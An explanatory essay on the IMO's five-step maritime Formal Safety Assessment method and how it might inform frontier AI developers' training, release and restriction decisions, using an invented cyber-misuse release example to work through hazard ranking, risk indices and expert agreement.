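# Maritime formal safety assessment and what it shows about risk analysis for frontier AI

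## What formal safety assessment is and which AI decisions it could inform

Formal safety assessment (FSA) is a five-step method that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses to judge proposed safety rules for ships. Analysts list what could go wrong, estimate how often it would happen and how much harm it would do, devise measures to reduce the risk, compare what each measure costs with what it achieves, and report to the governments that make the decision.

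Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, face similar choices about whether to build a model, whether to release it, and how much to spend on making it safer before release. They have no agreed method for weighing the harm a safeguard would prevent against its cost. FSA is one candidate, with about three decades of use to learn from.

### How the IMO makes ship safety rules

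Delegations from the IMO's member states meet in London in several committees. The Maritime Safety Committee and the Marine Environment Protection Committee are the two that matter for FSA. Governments and organisations with consultative status, such as industry associations, can propose new rules. Sub-committees of specialists work on the text.

The central treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). To amend it, the committee approves a draft, the Secretary-General circulates it to governments, and the committee adopts it at a later session. The process is slow. In a typical case, recorded in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, delegations in 2026 approved an amendment to give coastal states ships' routine position reports free of charge, with adoption planned for the next session and entry into force on 1 January 2032.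 The Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama, all large ship registries, reserved their positions. The IMO also issues non-binding guidance in circulars, including the FSA guidelines.

A rule of this sort puts costs on some states and their shipowners, while the benefit may go to others. This is partly why a formal method exists. The IMO's *Guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment (FSA)* (2002) list as one aim producing rule changes that are fair to the various parties and so help them reach consensus.

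### From Piper Alpha to the third revision

For a long time, ship safety rules usually came about because of disasters. The handbook chapter *Ship Formal Safety Assessment* gives several examples. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, IMO members debated the role of company management and eventually adopted a code on it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 hastened a convention on oil pollution and, later, double-hull requirements for tankers. In 1994 the ferry *Estonia* capsized in the Baltic, killing around 900 people, and new training standards for seafarers followed.

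The IMO presents FSA as the way out of this pattern. On its introductory page, *Formal Safety Assessment*, the IMO describes the older approach as largely piecemeal and reactive, and admits that public opinion and politics often shaped the resulting measures more than technical merit did. FSA was supposed to let regulators consider a hazard before it caused a serious accident, though the IMO traces FSA itself at least partly to a disaster, the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha offshore platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people.

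The United Kingdom proposed formal safety assessment to the IMO in 1993. After interim guidelines, the IMO issued full guidelines in April 2002, approved by its safety and environment committees, and has since revised them several times. The version now in force is the third revision of a later circular, MSC-MEPC.2/Circ.12/Rev.3 (Rev.3), which replaced Rev.2 from 2018. The IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee* (2024) records that the safety committee approved Rev.3 in December 2024, on condition that the environment committee also approved it. The environment committee did so in spring 2025. Rev.3 updated the methods, references and process flow chart. It also introduced a new threshold for cost-benefit assessment, according to *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 109)*, a summary by the Norwegian ship classification society DNV.

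*Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) has the best count of how often IMO members have used the method. It is by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members set technical standards for ships and inspect them. The paper gives the number of studies as "more than 15", but its annex has 25 entries. IACS notes that two of these, both on whether damaged passenger ships stay afloat, were not formal FSA reports. That leaves 23, or fewer than one a year since the British proposal. Seven concern bulk carriers. Others deal with liquefied gas carriers, cruise ships, electronic charts, helicopter landing areas, and fires on container ships and ferries.

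The list may be incomplete, since it omits a 2021–22 study of domestic passenger ships that the Philippine delegation described at the 2026 session. Until 2026, the studies were scattered among the papers of many meetings, and some were available only through links to outside websites. The IMO has now put the listed documents in one archive and plans to add the externally hosted reports. The method's main academic reviewers are Christos Kontovas and Harilaos Psaraftis, two researchers in maritime transport.

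### Four terms

A *hazard* is something with the potential to harm life, health, property or the environment, such as the diesel in the tanks of lorries on a ferry's vehicle deck. A *scenario* is a sequence of events from a first failure or act to a final outcome. In one scenario, an electrical fault sets a lorry alight, the crew notices late, the fire spreads, and passengers die during the evacuation. The same hazard can lead to another scenario, in which the same fault occurs but the sprinkler system works and nobody is injured.

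*Risk* is the combination of how often an outcome occurs and how severe it is. A small galley fire every few months may deserve as much attention as a fire that destroys a ferry once every few decades, which neither frequency nor severity alone would show.

Analysts put deaths and injuries on one scale by counting *equivalent fatalities*, with ten severe injuries counting as one death. For example, a hypothetical accident with two deaths and five severe injuries comes to 2 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.5 equivalent fatalities. The severity table in Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), a set of proposals for Rev.3, goes down to 0.01 equivalent fatalities for an accident with a single or minor injury.

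### The five steps

Before the steps begin, the decision makers define the problem and set the limits of the study. They then hand the study to a group of people experienced in the subject.

**Step 1 is to identify hazards**, or in the IMO's plain wording, to answer "What might go wrong?" Ship designers, operators and specialists in human error meet, sometimes for days, to work through possible accidents and their causes and effects. Part of this work is deliberately imaginative, because accident records contain only what has already happened. The group also uses statistics and existing rules, then ranks the scenarios by risk and drops the minor ones.

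In **step 2, risk analysis**, the analysts investigate how likely and how bad each of the more important scenarios is. They usually build a model from fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, and event trees, which follow it forward to its possible outcomes. They quantify the model with accident and failure data. Where there are no data, the guidelines allow calculation, simulation and recognised expert-judgement techniques. The result shows where the risk is concentrated.

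**Step 3, risk control options.** The group looks for measures that would make accidents rarer or less harmful, such as a better fire detector. It combines these measures into *risk control options*, each of which regulators can adopt or reject as one proposal. The analysts then rerun the model from step 2 with the measures in place to see how much risk each would remove.

**Step 4, cost-benefit assessment,** estimates the costs and benefits of each proposed control relative to the *base case*, the situation without that control. The costs cover the control's whole life, so they include training and inspection as well as purchase. The result is often a cost per death averted, which lets regulators compare a lifeboat rule with a hull rule.

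In **step 5, recommendations for decision-making**, the group reports the hazards, their risks and the cost-effectiveness of the alternatives, and recommends what to do given the limits of tolerable risk. The member states make the decision. A committee can reject a recommendation even if the risk and cost-effectiveness estimates support it, or adopt a measure without that support.

The steps are ordered, but analysts can return to earlier ones. In the 2002 flow chart, step 5 interacts with each of the other four, so an early finding about hazards can shape the recommendations directly, and analysts who doubt a recommendation can go back to the hazards. Decision makers who find the results insufficient can also restate the problem, or change the limits they set, and send the study back. The redrawn chart that Germany and IACS proposed for Rev.3 keeps the five steps, adds a preparatory step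 before them, and includes a check on whether the risk is under control.

### What the method is for

FSA is a procedure for developing regulations. It uses risk assessment techniques, such as fault trees, but is not itself one of them, and Germany and IACS also wanted to correct what they called a common misconception that it is. An FSA should therefore be judged on the question it addresses and the options it compares, as well as on its techniques, because a good fault tree does little to help if the question or the options are wrong.

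In 2002 the IMO recommended formal safety assessment mainly for proposals with far-reaching costs to society or the industry, or with heavy legislative and administrative burdens. It also included cases where everyone agrees that a risk should be reduced but nobody is clear about how. Even in these cases, the guidelines suggest starting with a rough analysis and adding detail only if the rough one cannot support a decision. A government or a consultative organisation can carry out a study to support its own proposal, so the people who do the analysis often want the rule to be adopted. An IMO committee can also ask for a study.

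### The decisions an AI developer faces

A developer makes safety decisions at several points in a model's life. Before a training run, it decides whether to build the model. Nobody can test the model at that stage, so any estimate of its abilities comes from earlier and smaller models. Once the model exists, the developer decides whether staff may use it internally, for example to write software or run experiments. It decides separately whether to release the model to the public and whether to restrict it, for example by limiting who may use it or which requests it will answer. The developer can impose restrictions from the start or after something has gone wrong.

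Several companies have published policies for these decisions, called *frontier safety frameworks*, that state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Governments and companies backed the idea in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five frameworks from 2025, by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, with international standards for risk management. Companies revise these documents, so details may have changed since, but the five had a common structure. The developer names a few severe risks in advance and sets a threshold for each, a level of capability at which it must take specified measures. It then tests its models against the thresholds.

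What this means in practice differs from one decision to the next:

- For a training run, a framework matters mainly as a possible brake. If tests on an existing model show that it has reached a threshold and the safeguards are not ready, the developer may have to stop further development.
- Internal use can also fall under a framework, since a threshold refers to what the model can do, whoever is using it. Whether a particular safeguard applies before outsiders have access depends on the company's wording.
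- Release is where the frameworks are most concrete. Test results go to a named person or group, who judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. At Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer made some of these judgements together with the chief executive; OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, with a committee of the board to oversee the process.
- As for restrictions, some frameworks include channels for reporting serious incidents, which can give a developer grounds to tighten the safeguards on a model already in use.

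Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers settle the possible outcomes beforehand: proceed, strengthen the safeguards, stop development or withhold release. They also recommend that developers explain how, "if at all", they weigh the risk left after safeguards against the expected benefits of release. They found that the frameworks often left implicit the definition of risk, the reasons for choosing a threshold and the way a test result translates into likelihood and severity.

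These gaps correspond closely to what FSA makes explicit. It defines risk and includes steps for estimating frequency and severity and for weighing costs against benefits. A capability threshold alone provides none of these. A test can show a developer that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but not how many attacks to expect, how much damage they would do, or which of two safeguards would prevent more damage per dollar.

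FSA is far from a perfect fit for decisions about releasing AI models, though. An FSA study concerns a rule for a whole class of ships, and an assembly of states decides whether to adopt it. In a release decision, a company judges its own product, often with competitors close behind. The position-report amendment will take more than five years from approval to entry into force, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months.

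Writing the framework itself comes closest to what the IMO does, because a threshold and its safeguards are a standing rule for every later model that reaches it. The developer also has time for a full study and can reuse it. Among decisions about a single model, release and restriction suit the method best. People can test the model, and the developer can estimate the costs of definite alternatives, such as releasing it as planned, adding stricter filters, limiting it to fewer users, or waiting. Internal use offers similar alternatives, but the developer is both the main beneficiary and the only party that can see what is happening. The decision to start a training run is the hardest case, since the group would be estimating the risks of a system whose abilities nobody has yet observed. Minor updates hardly need the method, for the same reason that the IMO reserved it for far-reaching proposals.

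## Before step 1: defining the problem and the system to be assessed

Before step 1, the people who commission an FSA study choose the problem it addresses, the ships it covers, the baseline for comparing new controls, and the unit for measuring exposure to risk. These choices determine much of what the study can find. Mistakes are hard to correct later because the analysts' model leaves out any accident outside the study's limits.

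### Stating the problem

The IMO's 2002 guidelines list what a problem definition may need to cover: the type and size of ship, the systems and operations concerned, outside influences such as traffic control, the category of accident, and the kinds of harm that count. The wording that Germany and IACS proposed for Rev.3 adds that a study may cover every category of accident or only one, such as fire, and ties the problem to particular existing or planned regulations. A study of ferry fires covers only part of the risk of travelling by ferry, so its result should not be read as the total.

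A usable problem statement for an AI developer names a decision and a kind of harm. An example is "How much would limiting access to a model's hacking skills reduce the damage from cyberattacks, and at what cost?" "Is this model safe?" would fail because it names neither. A developer that also worries about biological weapons needs a second study or a wider one.

### The generic ship and its AI counterpart

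A rule applies to many ships, so analysts work with a *generic model*, a description of the functions and features that all the ships under assessment share. *Offshore safety case approach and formal safety assessment of ships* (Wang, 2002) gives an example for container ships. Its generic ship is hypothetical rather than typical, and it has a life of 25 years, operates around the clock for 330 days a year, and has major maintenance every 30 months. Wang then describes what sets container ships apart. For instance, they are loaded very fast, and the containers arrive sealed. The crew learns what is inside from documents that hardly anyone cross-checks, so undeclared dangerous goods can get on board.

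The IMO treats a ship as a set of nested systems, which is why the model includes paperwork. In the 2002 guidelines, the technical system is at the centre and obeys physical laws. Around it are the people on board, then the organisation that manages the ship. The outermost layer is the environment in a broad sense, including pressure from everyone with an interest in shipping. Each layer affects the others.

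An AI system has similar layers, but some of them fit badly:

- **Technical system.** This is the model plus the software around it, such as tools and filters. A naval architect can calculate from drawings whether a hull will bear a load. Nobody can do the same for a model's behaviour, so the description has to rest on tests.
- **Crew.** A ship's crew is small, trained and certified, and is in danger itself if the ship sinks. A public model may have millions of users about whom the developer knows little, and a few of them want to cause harm. They have more in common with the shippers of sealed containers than with a crew. A model that carries out long tasks on its own also takes over part of the crew's work.
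- **Management.** The developer's procedures for monitoring and responding to incidents correspond quite well to those of a shipping company. The complication is that other companies build products on the same model and have procedures of their own.
- **Outside environment.** Competitors, regulators and the state of the world's software all belong here, and so do attackers. Storms do not look for a ship's weak points, whereas attackers change their methods in response to each new safeguard.

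The layers help to decide what the "ship" should be in an AI assessment. For a release decision, the sensible unit is the whole product as users will encounter it, including the model, its tools, and any filter or identity check between them and the user. The model alone is too small a unit, since a model that finds software flaws can do more damage if it can also run code and scan networks. If the developer publishes the model's parameters for download, however, outsiders can remove the safeguards, and the unit becomes the model plus whatever tools they attach.

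A regulation or company policy needs a class instead, such as all models that can break into well-defended systems without expert help. It is harder to tell which models belong to such a class than which ships belong to a type, because a ship's length and cargo are on record, while a model's abilities have to be tested and a test can miss some of them. An industry-wide class would also require data from competing companies, which has been a problem in shipping too. Wang notes that classification societies and shipping companies held detailed data on container ships but were reluctant to release them, mainly because of competition.

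### The base case and the ship-year

Analysts compare every proposed control with the base case, so an error in it affects all the results. Wang says that the base case should reflect what actually happens rather than what is supposed to happen. If a ferry's crew habitually wedges the fire doors open, the base case should treat them as open. Similarly, refusal training teaches an AI model to decline harmful requests, but if testers can still get working attack code in 5 of 100 attempts, the base case should include those failures.

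Before a release, though, nobody outside the company uses the model. A developer could take this as the base case and treat every form of release as an increase in risk. Or it could start from release with the usual safeguards, which makes withholding the model one of the control options, with costs and benefits like any other. The second approach is closer to how FSA works, but it makes release look normal and caution look like it needs justifying, so the developer should report the no-release case as well.

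The base case must also account for other companies' models. If criminals can get similar help elsewhere, some attacks would happen anyway, and the analysts must say whether to count them.

Frequencies need a unit of exposure. In shipping this is usually the ship-year, one ship in service for one year. If 20 ships have two serious fires between them in five years, the frequency is 2 ÷ (20 × 5) = 0.02 fires per ship-year. The rarest events in the frequency table from Germany and IACS happen once in the 20-year lifetime of a world fleet of 5,000 ships, or 1 ÷ (20 × 5,000) = 0.00001 per ship-year. Other industries use other units. Aviation, for example, has limits per flying hour.

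The AI counterpart of the ship-year is the *model-year*, one year in which one AI model is available to users. It suits a release decision, but it doesn't reflect how much people use the model. A trial with 1,000 users and a product with 100 million both add one model-year per year, so any estimate should state the expected number of users. Model-years also accumulate slowly. Fifty models in service for two years would produce 100 model-years, while a fleet of 5,000 ships produces 100 ship-years in just over a week.

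### A rule for a class or an argument for one system

For individual systems, engineers have another tool, the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965.

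After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain required safety cases for offshore installations as well. Wang describes the system, which took effect in 1993. An operator must submit a safety case for each installation and cannot legally run it until the regulator accepts the case. In the case, the operator describes the installation and its hazards, argues that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and sets out procedures for normal running and emergencies. The case can include numerical targets. For example, the refuge where workers shelter should lose its integrity less than once in 1,000 platform-years. But the regulator is unlikely to accept a case on numbers alone, because the inputs are uncertain.

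FSA covers a whole class of ships, so it has to ignore features peculiar to one ship, which may be what a safety case is about. Wang sees no conflict between FSA and safety cases, since an owner can apply to one ship the same reasoning that a regulator applies to all ships of its type.

A safety case is the better fit for an AI release decision, because the developer has to judge a specific product and its safeguards. FSA is better for a regulation or company policy, where the main task is to compare possible rules and their costs across many models. The division is not strict, since offshore operators also compare costs and benefits when deciding which safety measures are worthwhile.

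Anthropic and Google DeepMind already include safety cases in their frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. But Feakins and colleagues object that most of this work covers only deployment, where the argument is that a model is safe to release because testers found nothing dangerous. They point out that aerospace systems are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. A proper safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired.

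A developer does have to make a decision at the moment of release, but this criticism is fair, so the case should include earlier evidence, such as what the developer did during training to limit dangerous knowledge. A separate weakness arises if the developer approves its own safety case. Offshore cases go to an outside regulator, which is much of the reason the arrangement worked there.

### How the IMO handled ships steered by software

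In May 2026 the IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which covers cargo ships with functions that software performs or that people control remotely. It has applied since 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the IMO will collect operating experience, and a mandatory code will enter into force in 2032 at the earliest. A human master remains responsible for the ship and must be able to intervene, but need not be on board.

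The code works much like a safety case regime. It sets goals, does not prescribe the technical means, and has the flag state's administration approve each ship. The applicant describes how and where the ship will operate, then takes the ship through preliminary design, testing and final approval. During testing, the ship can sail on a provisional certificate for a period and in an area that the administration specifies. An AI developer does something similar when it gives a small group of users access to a model before wider release.

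Under the chapter on risk assessment, the applicant may assess the whole ship or individual functions, as long as the assessment considers how a failure in one function affects the others. It covers fire, software failures, cyber incidents and events that could disrupt several systems at once. Where designers cannot eliminate a hazard, they should add independent layers of protection, with more layers for greater risks. The benchmark is the safety expected of a conventional ship. AI has no obvious equivalent, since it is unclear what the conventional version of a frontier model would be.

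The chapter contains no cost-benefit step, and its list of reference methods omits the FSA guidelines. FSA is a method for making rules rather than approving ships, so these omissions do not mean that the IMO has rejected it. They do suggest that class-wide analysis is not enough when designs are new and differ a lot.

Chaal, Bolbot and colleagues (2023), in *From Aviation to Maritime*, had already argued that the FSA guidelines and other maritime rules lack the detail needed to design autonomous ship systems. Shipping has criteria for the risk of a whole ship, but these are hard to apply to a single system. The designer of a collision-avoidance system needs to know how often that system may fail. Aviation standards give such targets, with stricter limits for failures that have worse effects. Chaal and colleagues propose adapting them for ships, although they note that transferring risk criteria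 between industries is generally not recommended. AI developers would face the same gap, since an engineer can't work out how often a misuse filter may fail from a tolerable number of deaths per model-year alone.

Others have tried to supply the missing detail. For the European Maritime Safety Agency, DNV (2021) worked on a risk assessment tool for autonomous ships, starting with a generic framework that includes a mission model and a tree of functions. Chaal and colleagues say the tool rates how severe a failure would be and how effective the safeguards are, but not how often the failure occurs. Leaving out frequency would spare AI assessors a very uncertain estimate, but they could not then calculate the cost per death averted.

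Goerlandt (2025), in *Risk assessment validity in the MASS Code*, criticised a September 2024 draft of the code for requiring suitable methods while paying little attention to which ones suit autonomous ships. Goerlandt considers fault trees and similar techniques, which follow chains of cause and effect, a poor fit for systems in which many organisations and machines influence one another. Goerlandt also criticised the draft for having no real quality requirements, even though different teams can produce quite different hazard lists and risk ratings. Without such requirements, people may trust an assessment that does not deserve it. The adopted code refers to Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, one of the methods Goerlandt recommended, and requires applicants to verify that their safeguards work. However, its risk chapter includes no test for whether the list of hazards is complete.

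### How long an assessment stays valid

A full FSA for every release is hardly feasible, because an AI developer may replace a model within months, possibly before analysts have finished assessing it.

A class-level study can stay valid for longer, provided its assumptions still hold. Germany and IACS wanted the guidelines to state that an assessment is valid only for a specific point in time, and that recent changes in design, operation or regulation can make historical data a poor guide to current risk. An AI study could list the conditions it depends on, such as a ceiling on measured hacking ability, a set of permitted tools and a maximum failure rate for the safeguards. A new model would then need only a short check if it met these conditions, and a new analysis if it did not.

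Under the autonomous ships code, the applicant similarly repeats the relevant part of the risk assessment if a change affects how the ship operates. Even adding a second ship to a remote control centre approved for one may require a review, and software updates that could affect security or stability can require a new survey.

An assessment of a class of models can remain valid through a series of minor releases, but probably not through a jump in ability. If every new model exceeds the ability ceiling set for the class, the assessment only ever covers the previous generation. Setting the ceiling far above current abilities would keep the assessment valid for longer, but the analysts would then be guessing about models that nobody has tested. An assessment can also become outdated without any new release, because attackers find better ways to use the old model.

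### An illustrative release decision

Suppose a developer is considering general release of a model it has trained that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The case and all its numbers are invented. Applying FSA to a single release takes the method beyond its intended use, but the developer has several alternatives to compare, and simply arguing that the model is safe enough would not compare them.

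| Element | Choice in the illustrative example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release the model to the general public, and with what safeguards |
| System | The model and its tools as an online product; the developer keeps the parameters |
| Base case | General release with ordinary refusal training, including its actual failures |
| Unit of exposure | One model-year |
| Harm to people | Equivalent fatalities from cyberattacks that would not have happened without the model |
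| Scenario A | Criminals use the model for attacks that each do limited harm |
| Scenario D | One attack on essential services, such as electricity or water, kills very many people |

Scenarios A and D are the ends of a range, and analysts can add others between them in step 1 before ranking them all. Scenario A resembles crimes that already happen, so analysts have some records to use when they estimate its frequency in step 2. For scenario D, they would have to rely mostly on modelling and expert judgement.

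## Step 1: finding and ranking the hazards

Step 1 produces a ranked list of scenarios for the analysts to study in step 2. The group can miss a hazard by never thinking of it, or by ranking it so low that nobody looks at it again. Either way, the hazard is left out of the rest of the assessment, however carefully the analysts model the other risks.

### How a hazard session runs

The search for hazards combines creative and analytical work. Experts meet to imagine accidents, and analysts go through statistics, rules and checklists of known dangers, such as ignition sources.

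One format for the experts' meeting is the "what if" technique, which the IMO describes in an appendix to Rev.2. It takes 7 to 10 people, usually senior, who know their part of the subject in detail. They first go through drawings and explain to each other how the system works and how it can fail. A facilitator then asks "What if" questions about topics such as operating errors, wrong measurements, broken equipment, leaks and outside influences. For a ferry, the facilitator might ask, "What if the lorries are parked so close together that the crew can't reach the fire?" When the group runs out of ideas, it checks the list against past accidents. It then puts the hazards in a logical order and agrees on the report before the meeting ends. The process takes about three days, and the IMO advises splitting up any task that needs longer.

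A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is more systematic. The team goes through the design piece by piece and asks how each piece could deviate from what it is supposed to do, usually using fixed guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a fuel pipe, "no flow" stops the engine, while "more pressure" could burst the pipe and spray fuel onto a hot surface. Teams can repeat the study as the design develops, with different specialists each time.

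Failure mode and effects analysis starts from components. For every pump, valve or sensor, analysts ask how it can fail and what the failure would do to the surrounding system and the ship. The method is good at finding single failures that can disable a whole system. It is much worse at identifying accidents in which several things go slightly wrong together or nothing breaks at all.

All three techniques can be applied to the illustrative AI release from the previous section, at least on paper:

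| Technique | On a ferry | For the illustrative AI release |
|---|---|---|
| What if | What if a lorry catches fire while most of the crew is asleep? | What if a criminal splits an attack into requests that each look harmless? |
| HAZOP | "Less": too little water reaches the sprinklers | "More": the model keeps trying after it should have given up |
| Failure mode analysis | A smoke detector stops working and gives no warning | A misuse filter stops running after an update and nobody notices |

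The analytical part depends on the quality of accident records. In IACS's *Comments on the report of the Experts Group on Formal Safety Assessment* (2022), the classification societies warn that some serious accidents have no published investigation report, and that ships under-report accidents in general. They conclude that investigation reports are useful but should not be the only basis for identifying safety issues. They also want a study's scope to state the dates and severity of the accidents it counts.

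### Scoring frequency and severity

The group then ranks its scenarios. In Rev.2's sample tables, each scenario gets a frequency index (FI) from 1 to 7 and a severity index (SI) from 1 to 4. Both scales are logarithmic, so each extra point means ten times as often or ten times as bad. Rev.2 does not write out the formulas behind the tables, but Germany and IACS did so in their 2024 proposal:

FI = 6 + log F

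SI = 3 + log S

F is the number of times the scenario happens per ship-year, S is the number of equivalent fatalities each time, and the logarithms are base 10. Something that happens once a year on every ship scores 6 for frequency, and an accident that kills one person scores 3 for severity. The *risk index* is the sum of the two scores.

Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so the risk index equals 9 + log(F × S), where F × S is the expected number of equivalent fatalities per ship-year. An index of 9 means one expected equivalent fatality per ship-year, and an index of 8 means one every ten ship-years.

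In the illustrative release decision, F is measured per model-year. Suppose the analysts estimate that scenario A, a criminal attack with limited harm, such as ransomware that delays treatment at a hospital, happens once per model-year and causes one equivalent fatality. They estimate that scenario D, the attack on essential services, would happen once in 1,000 model-years and cause 10,000 equivalent fatalities. These numbers are invented.

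| Scenario | F | S | FI | SI | Risk index | Risk index if severity stops at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 0.001 | 10,000 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

D ranks above A because its expected toll is ten deaths per model-year against one. If the analysts copy Rev.2's sample severity table, the order reverses. The table's top category is 4, for around ten deaths, so D gets a total of 7, which corresponds to an expected toll of 0.01 deaths per model-year, a thousand times too low. A group that kept only scenarios scoring 8 or more would discard D, the worst scenario on its list.

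The IMO meant the table as an example for ordinary maritime safety problems, and Rev.2 notes that passenger ships may need other categories. On a cargo ship with a crew of 20, ten deaths is close to the worst that can happen to the people on board. The danger is that people will treat the example as a standard, as Germany and IACS feared.

### Keeping rare catastrophes on the list

To prevent such misreadings, Germany and IACS proposed printing the word "example" in bold and underlined, and adding a footnote suggesting severity scores above 4 for accidents with more deaths. They explained that these scores become necessary above 100 deaths, although their own formula already gives 100 deaths a score of 5. Calculating the score from the formula avoids the problem, since the formula has no upper limit.

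Germany and IACS proposed a separate paragraph on extremely unlikely catastrophes with no historical data. Groups should assess these properly in the ranking and not discard them because of their low frequency. Such an event would show up in the records only with a larger sample or a longer period of observation, and often neither is available. In the illustrative example, 50 models in service would produce one scenario D about every 20 years on average, so a few years without one would be little evidence of whether the estimate was right.

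They also suggested that a group could skip the ranking if it passes every relevant hazard on to step 2. This is the safest way to keep rare catastrophes in the analysis, but it only works if the list is short enough for the analysts to study every hazard on it.

The Maritime Safety Committee received these proposals at the December 2024 session where it approved Rev.3. DNV's summary of Rev.3 is too general to show which of the proposed passages the committee adopted, and the IMO's public page on FSA still lists Rev.2 as the current version. This uncertainty matters little for the calculation, because the formulas reproduce every value in the old sample tables and extend them.

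Even without a cap, D's rank depends on an expert's guess about its frequency. If the true frequency were once in 10,000 model-years instead of once in 1,000, D would score 9 and tie with A, and no records exist to distinguish the two frequencies. A group should therefore try the ranking with several plausible frequencies before it drops any hazard.

### When the experts disagree

Much of step 1 is judgement, so the IMO asks groups that rank hazards by expert opinion to report how closely the experts agreed. Agreement is measured by the *concordance coefficient*, W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. In Rev.2, a W above 0.7 counts as good agreement, 0.5 to 0.7 as medium, and below 0.5 as poor.

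Suppose three experts rank four scenarios in the illustrative example, giving 1 to the greatest risk. Scenarios B and C are two other attacks that the group has placed between A and D in severity.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of ranks | 6 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

If the experts' rankings cancelled each other out completely, every scenario would have the same sum, 7.5. W measures how far the actual sums are from that. The differences are −1.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 3.5, and their squares add up to 17. Identical rankings would have given sums of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and squares adding up to 45. So W = 17 ÷ 45 = 0.38, which is poor. For J experts and I scenarios, with R as the sum of ranks for each scenario, the general formula is:

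W = 12 × Σ(R − J(I + 1)/2)² ÷ (J² × (I³ − I))

The W of 0.38 is only slightly above what chance would produce. Experts who ranked the scenarios at random would get an average W of 1 ÷ J, which is 0.33 for a group of three. For ten experts the average would be only 0.1, so a W of 0.38 would suggest some real agreement. The IMO's thresholds don't adjust for group size.

Experts can agree on a wrong ranking, so a high W does not show that the ranking is right. If expert 3 adopted expert 1's ranking, W would rise to 0.91, but all three experts would then put D last, although by the numbers in the table above it is a greater risk than A. People with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, and people who have never seen a catastrophe may all underrate the risk of one. When W is low, asking the dissenting expert for reasons is more useful than pressing for agreement. Expert 3, for example,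 may know something about how hospitals cope with ransomware that the others don't.

### Criticisms of ranking and of expert opinion

*Formal safety assessment: A critical review* (Kontovas and Psaraftis, 2009) reviews every step of the method for pitfalls and proposes changes to make it more transparent and objective. In step 1, ranking and expert opinion are the obvious places to look for pitfalls, because small choices there can change the result in ways that are hard to notice afterwards.

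One such choice is how finely the group divides its scenarios. Scenario A scores 9 as a single item. If the group splits it into ten equally common kinds of crime, each happens 0.1 times per model-year and scores 8. The total risk is the same, but a cut-off between 8 and 9 would now remove all of A from the study. The ranking is only a screening tool, and step 2 adds up the risk properly, but only for the scenarios that pass the screening. To avoid overlooking the risk from the rest, the group can report which scenarios it dropped and their combined risk.

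The index also treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as equal to 1,000 accidents with one death each. Some people would say a single large disaster is worse, and the IMO has separate tools for this in later steps. For a first ranking, counting every death equally is at least easy to understand.

Germany and IACS defended expert opinion as essential where there are no historical data, and as a way to improve the data that exist. But they wanted the guidelines to require that groups document the assumptions and reasoning behind each judgement. A later reader could then see whether an expert put D last because of evidence about power grids or because nothing of the kind had happened before, though the judgement could still be wrong.

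Praetorius, Graziano and colleagues make a different complaint in *FRAM in FSA*, that the guidelines prefer quantitative methods and give no specific guidance on how to obtain input from experts. The second point is a little harsh, since the guidelines do include instructions for the "what if" meeting, though these deal more with running the meeting than with drawing out what each participant knows.

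They suggest the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts describe the functions that people and machines carry out in normal operation, such as keeping a lookout or handing over a watch, instead of asking what could break. For each function, they note what it needs, what controls it and how much time it has. They then examine how ordinary variations in several functions could combine. For example, a slightly late handover and a slightly hurried radio check may each be harmless alone but lead to a collision together.

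Praetorius and colleagues tried this in two focus groups, with six participants in total, who worked on one scenario with both FRAM and a fault tree. They concluded that FRAM could complement existing tools for hazard identification. A pilot this small can show that FRAM turns up ideas that a fault tree does not, but not that the extra hazards matter or that another group would find the same ones. The approach still looks promising for AI systems, where much of the worry is about harm that occurs while every component works as designed.

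### Misuse, and systems that pursue goals

In the FSA guidelines, the IMO defines an accident as an unintended event that involves death, injury, or loss of or damage to a ship, other property or the environment. Read literally, the definition excludes both A and D, since the attackers intend them. If a study of the illustrative AI release followed the IMO's wording, it would leave out the model's main risks.

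Shipping can accept this because it assesses deliberate attacks separately. Under the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, in force since 2004, ships and ports have their own security assessments for threats such as hijackings and bombs. An AI developer cannot separate accidents from deliberate attacks so easily. A model's skill at finding software flaws can do damage when a criminal asks for help or when the model itself makes a mistake, and some safeguards have to cover both.

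Analysts can easily fix the definition by deleting "unintended". They would also need to consult different people, such as fraud investigators and professional hackers who test companies' defences. The new wording won't keep their list of hazards up to date, though, because attackers adapt to each safeguard.

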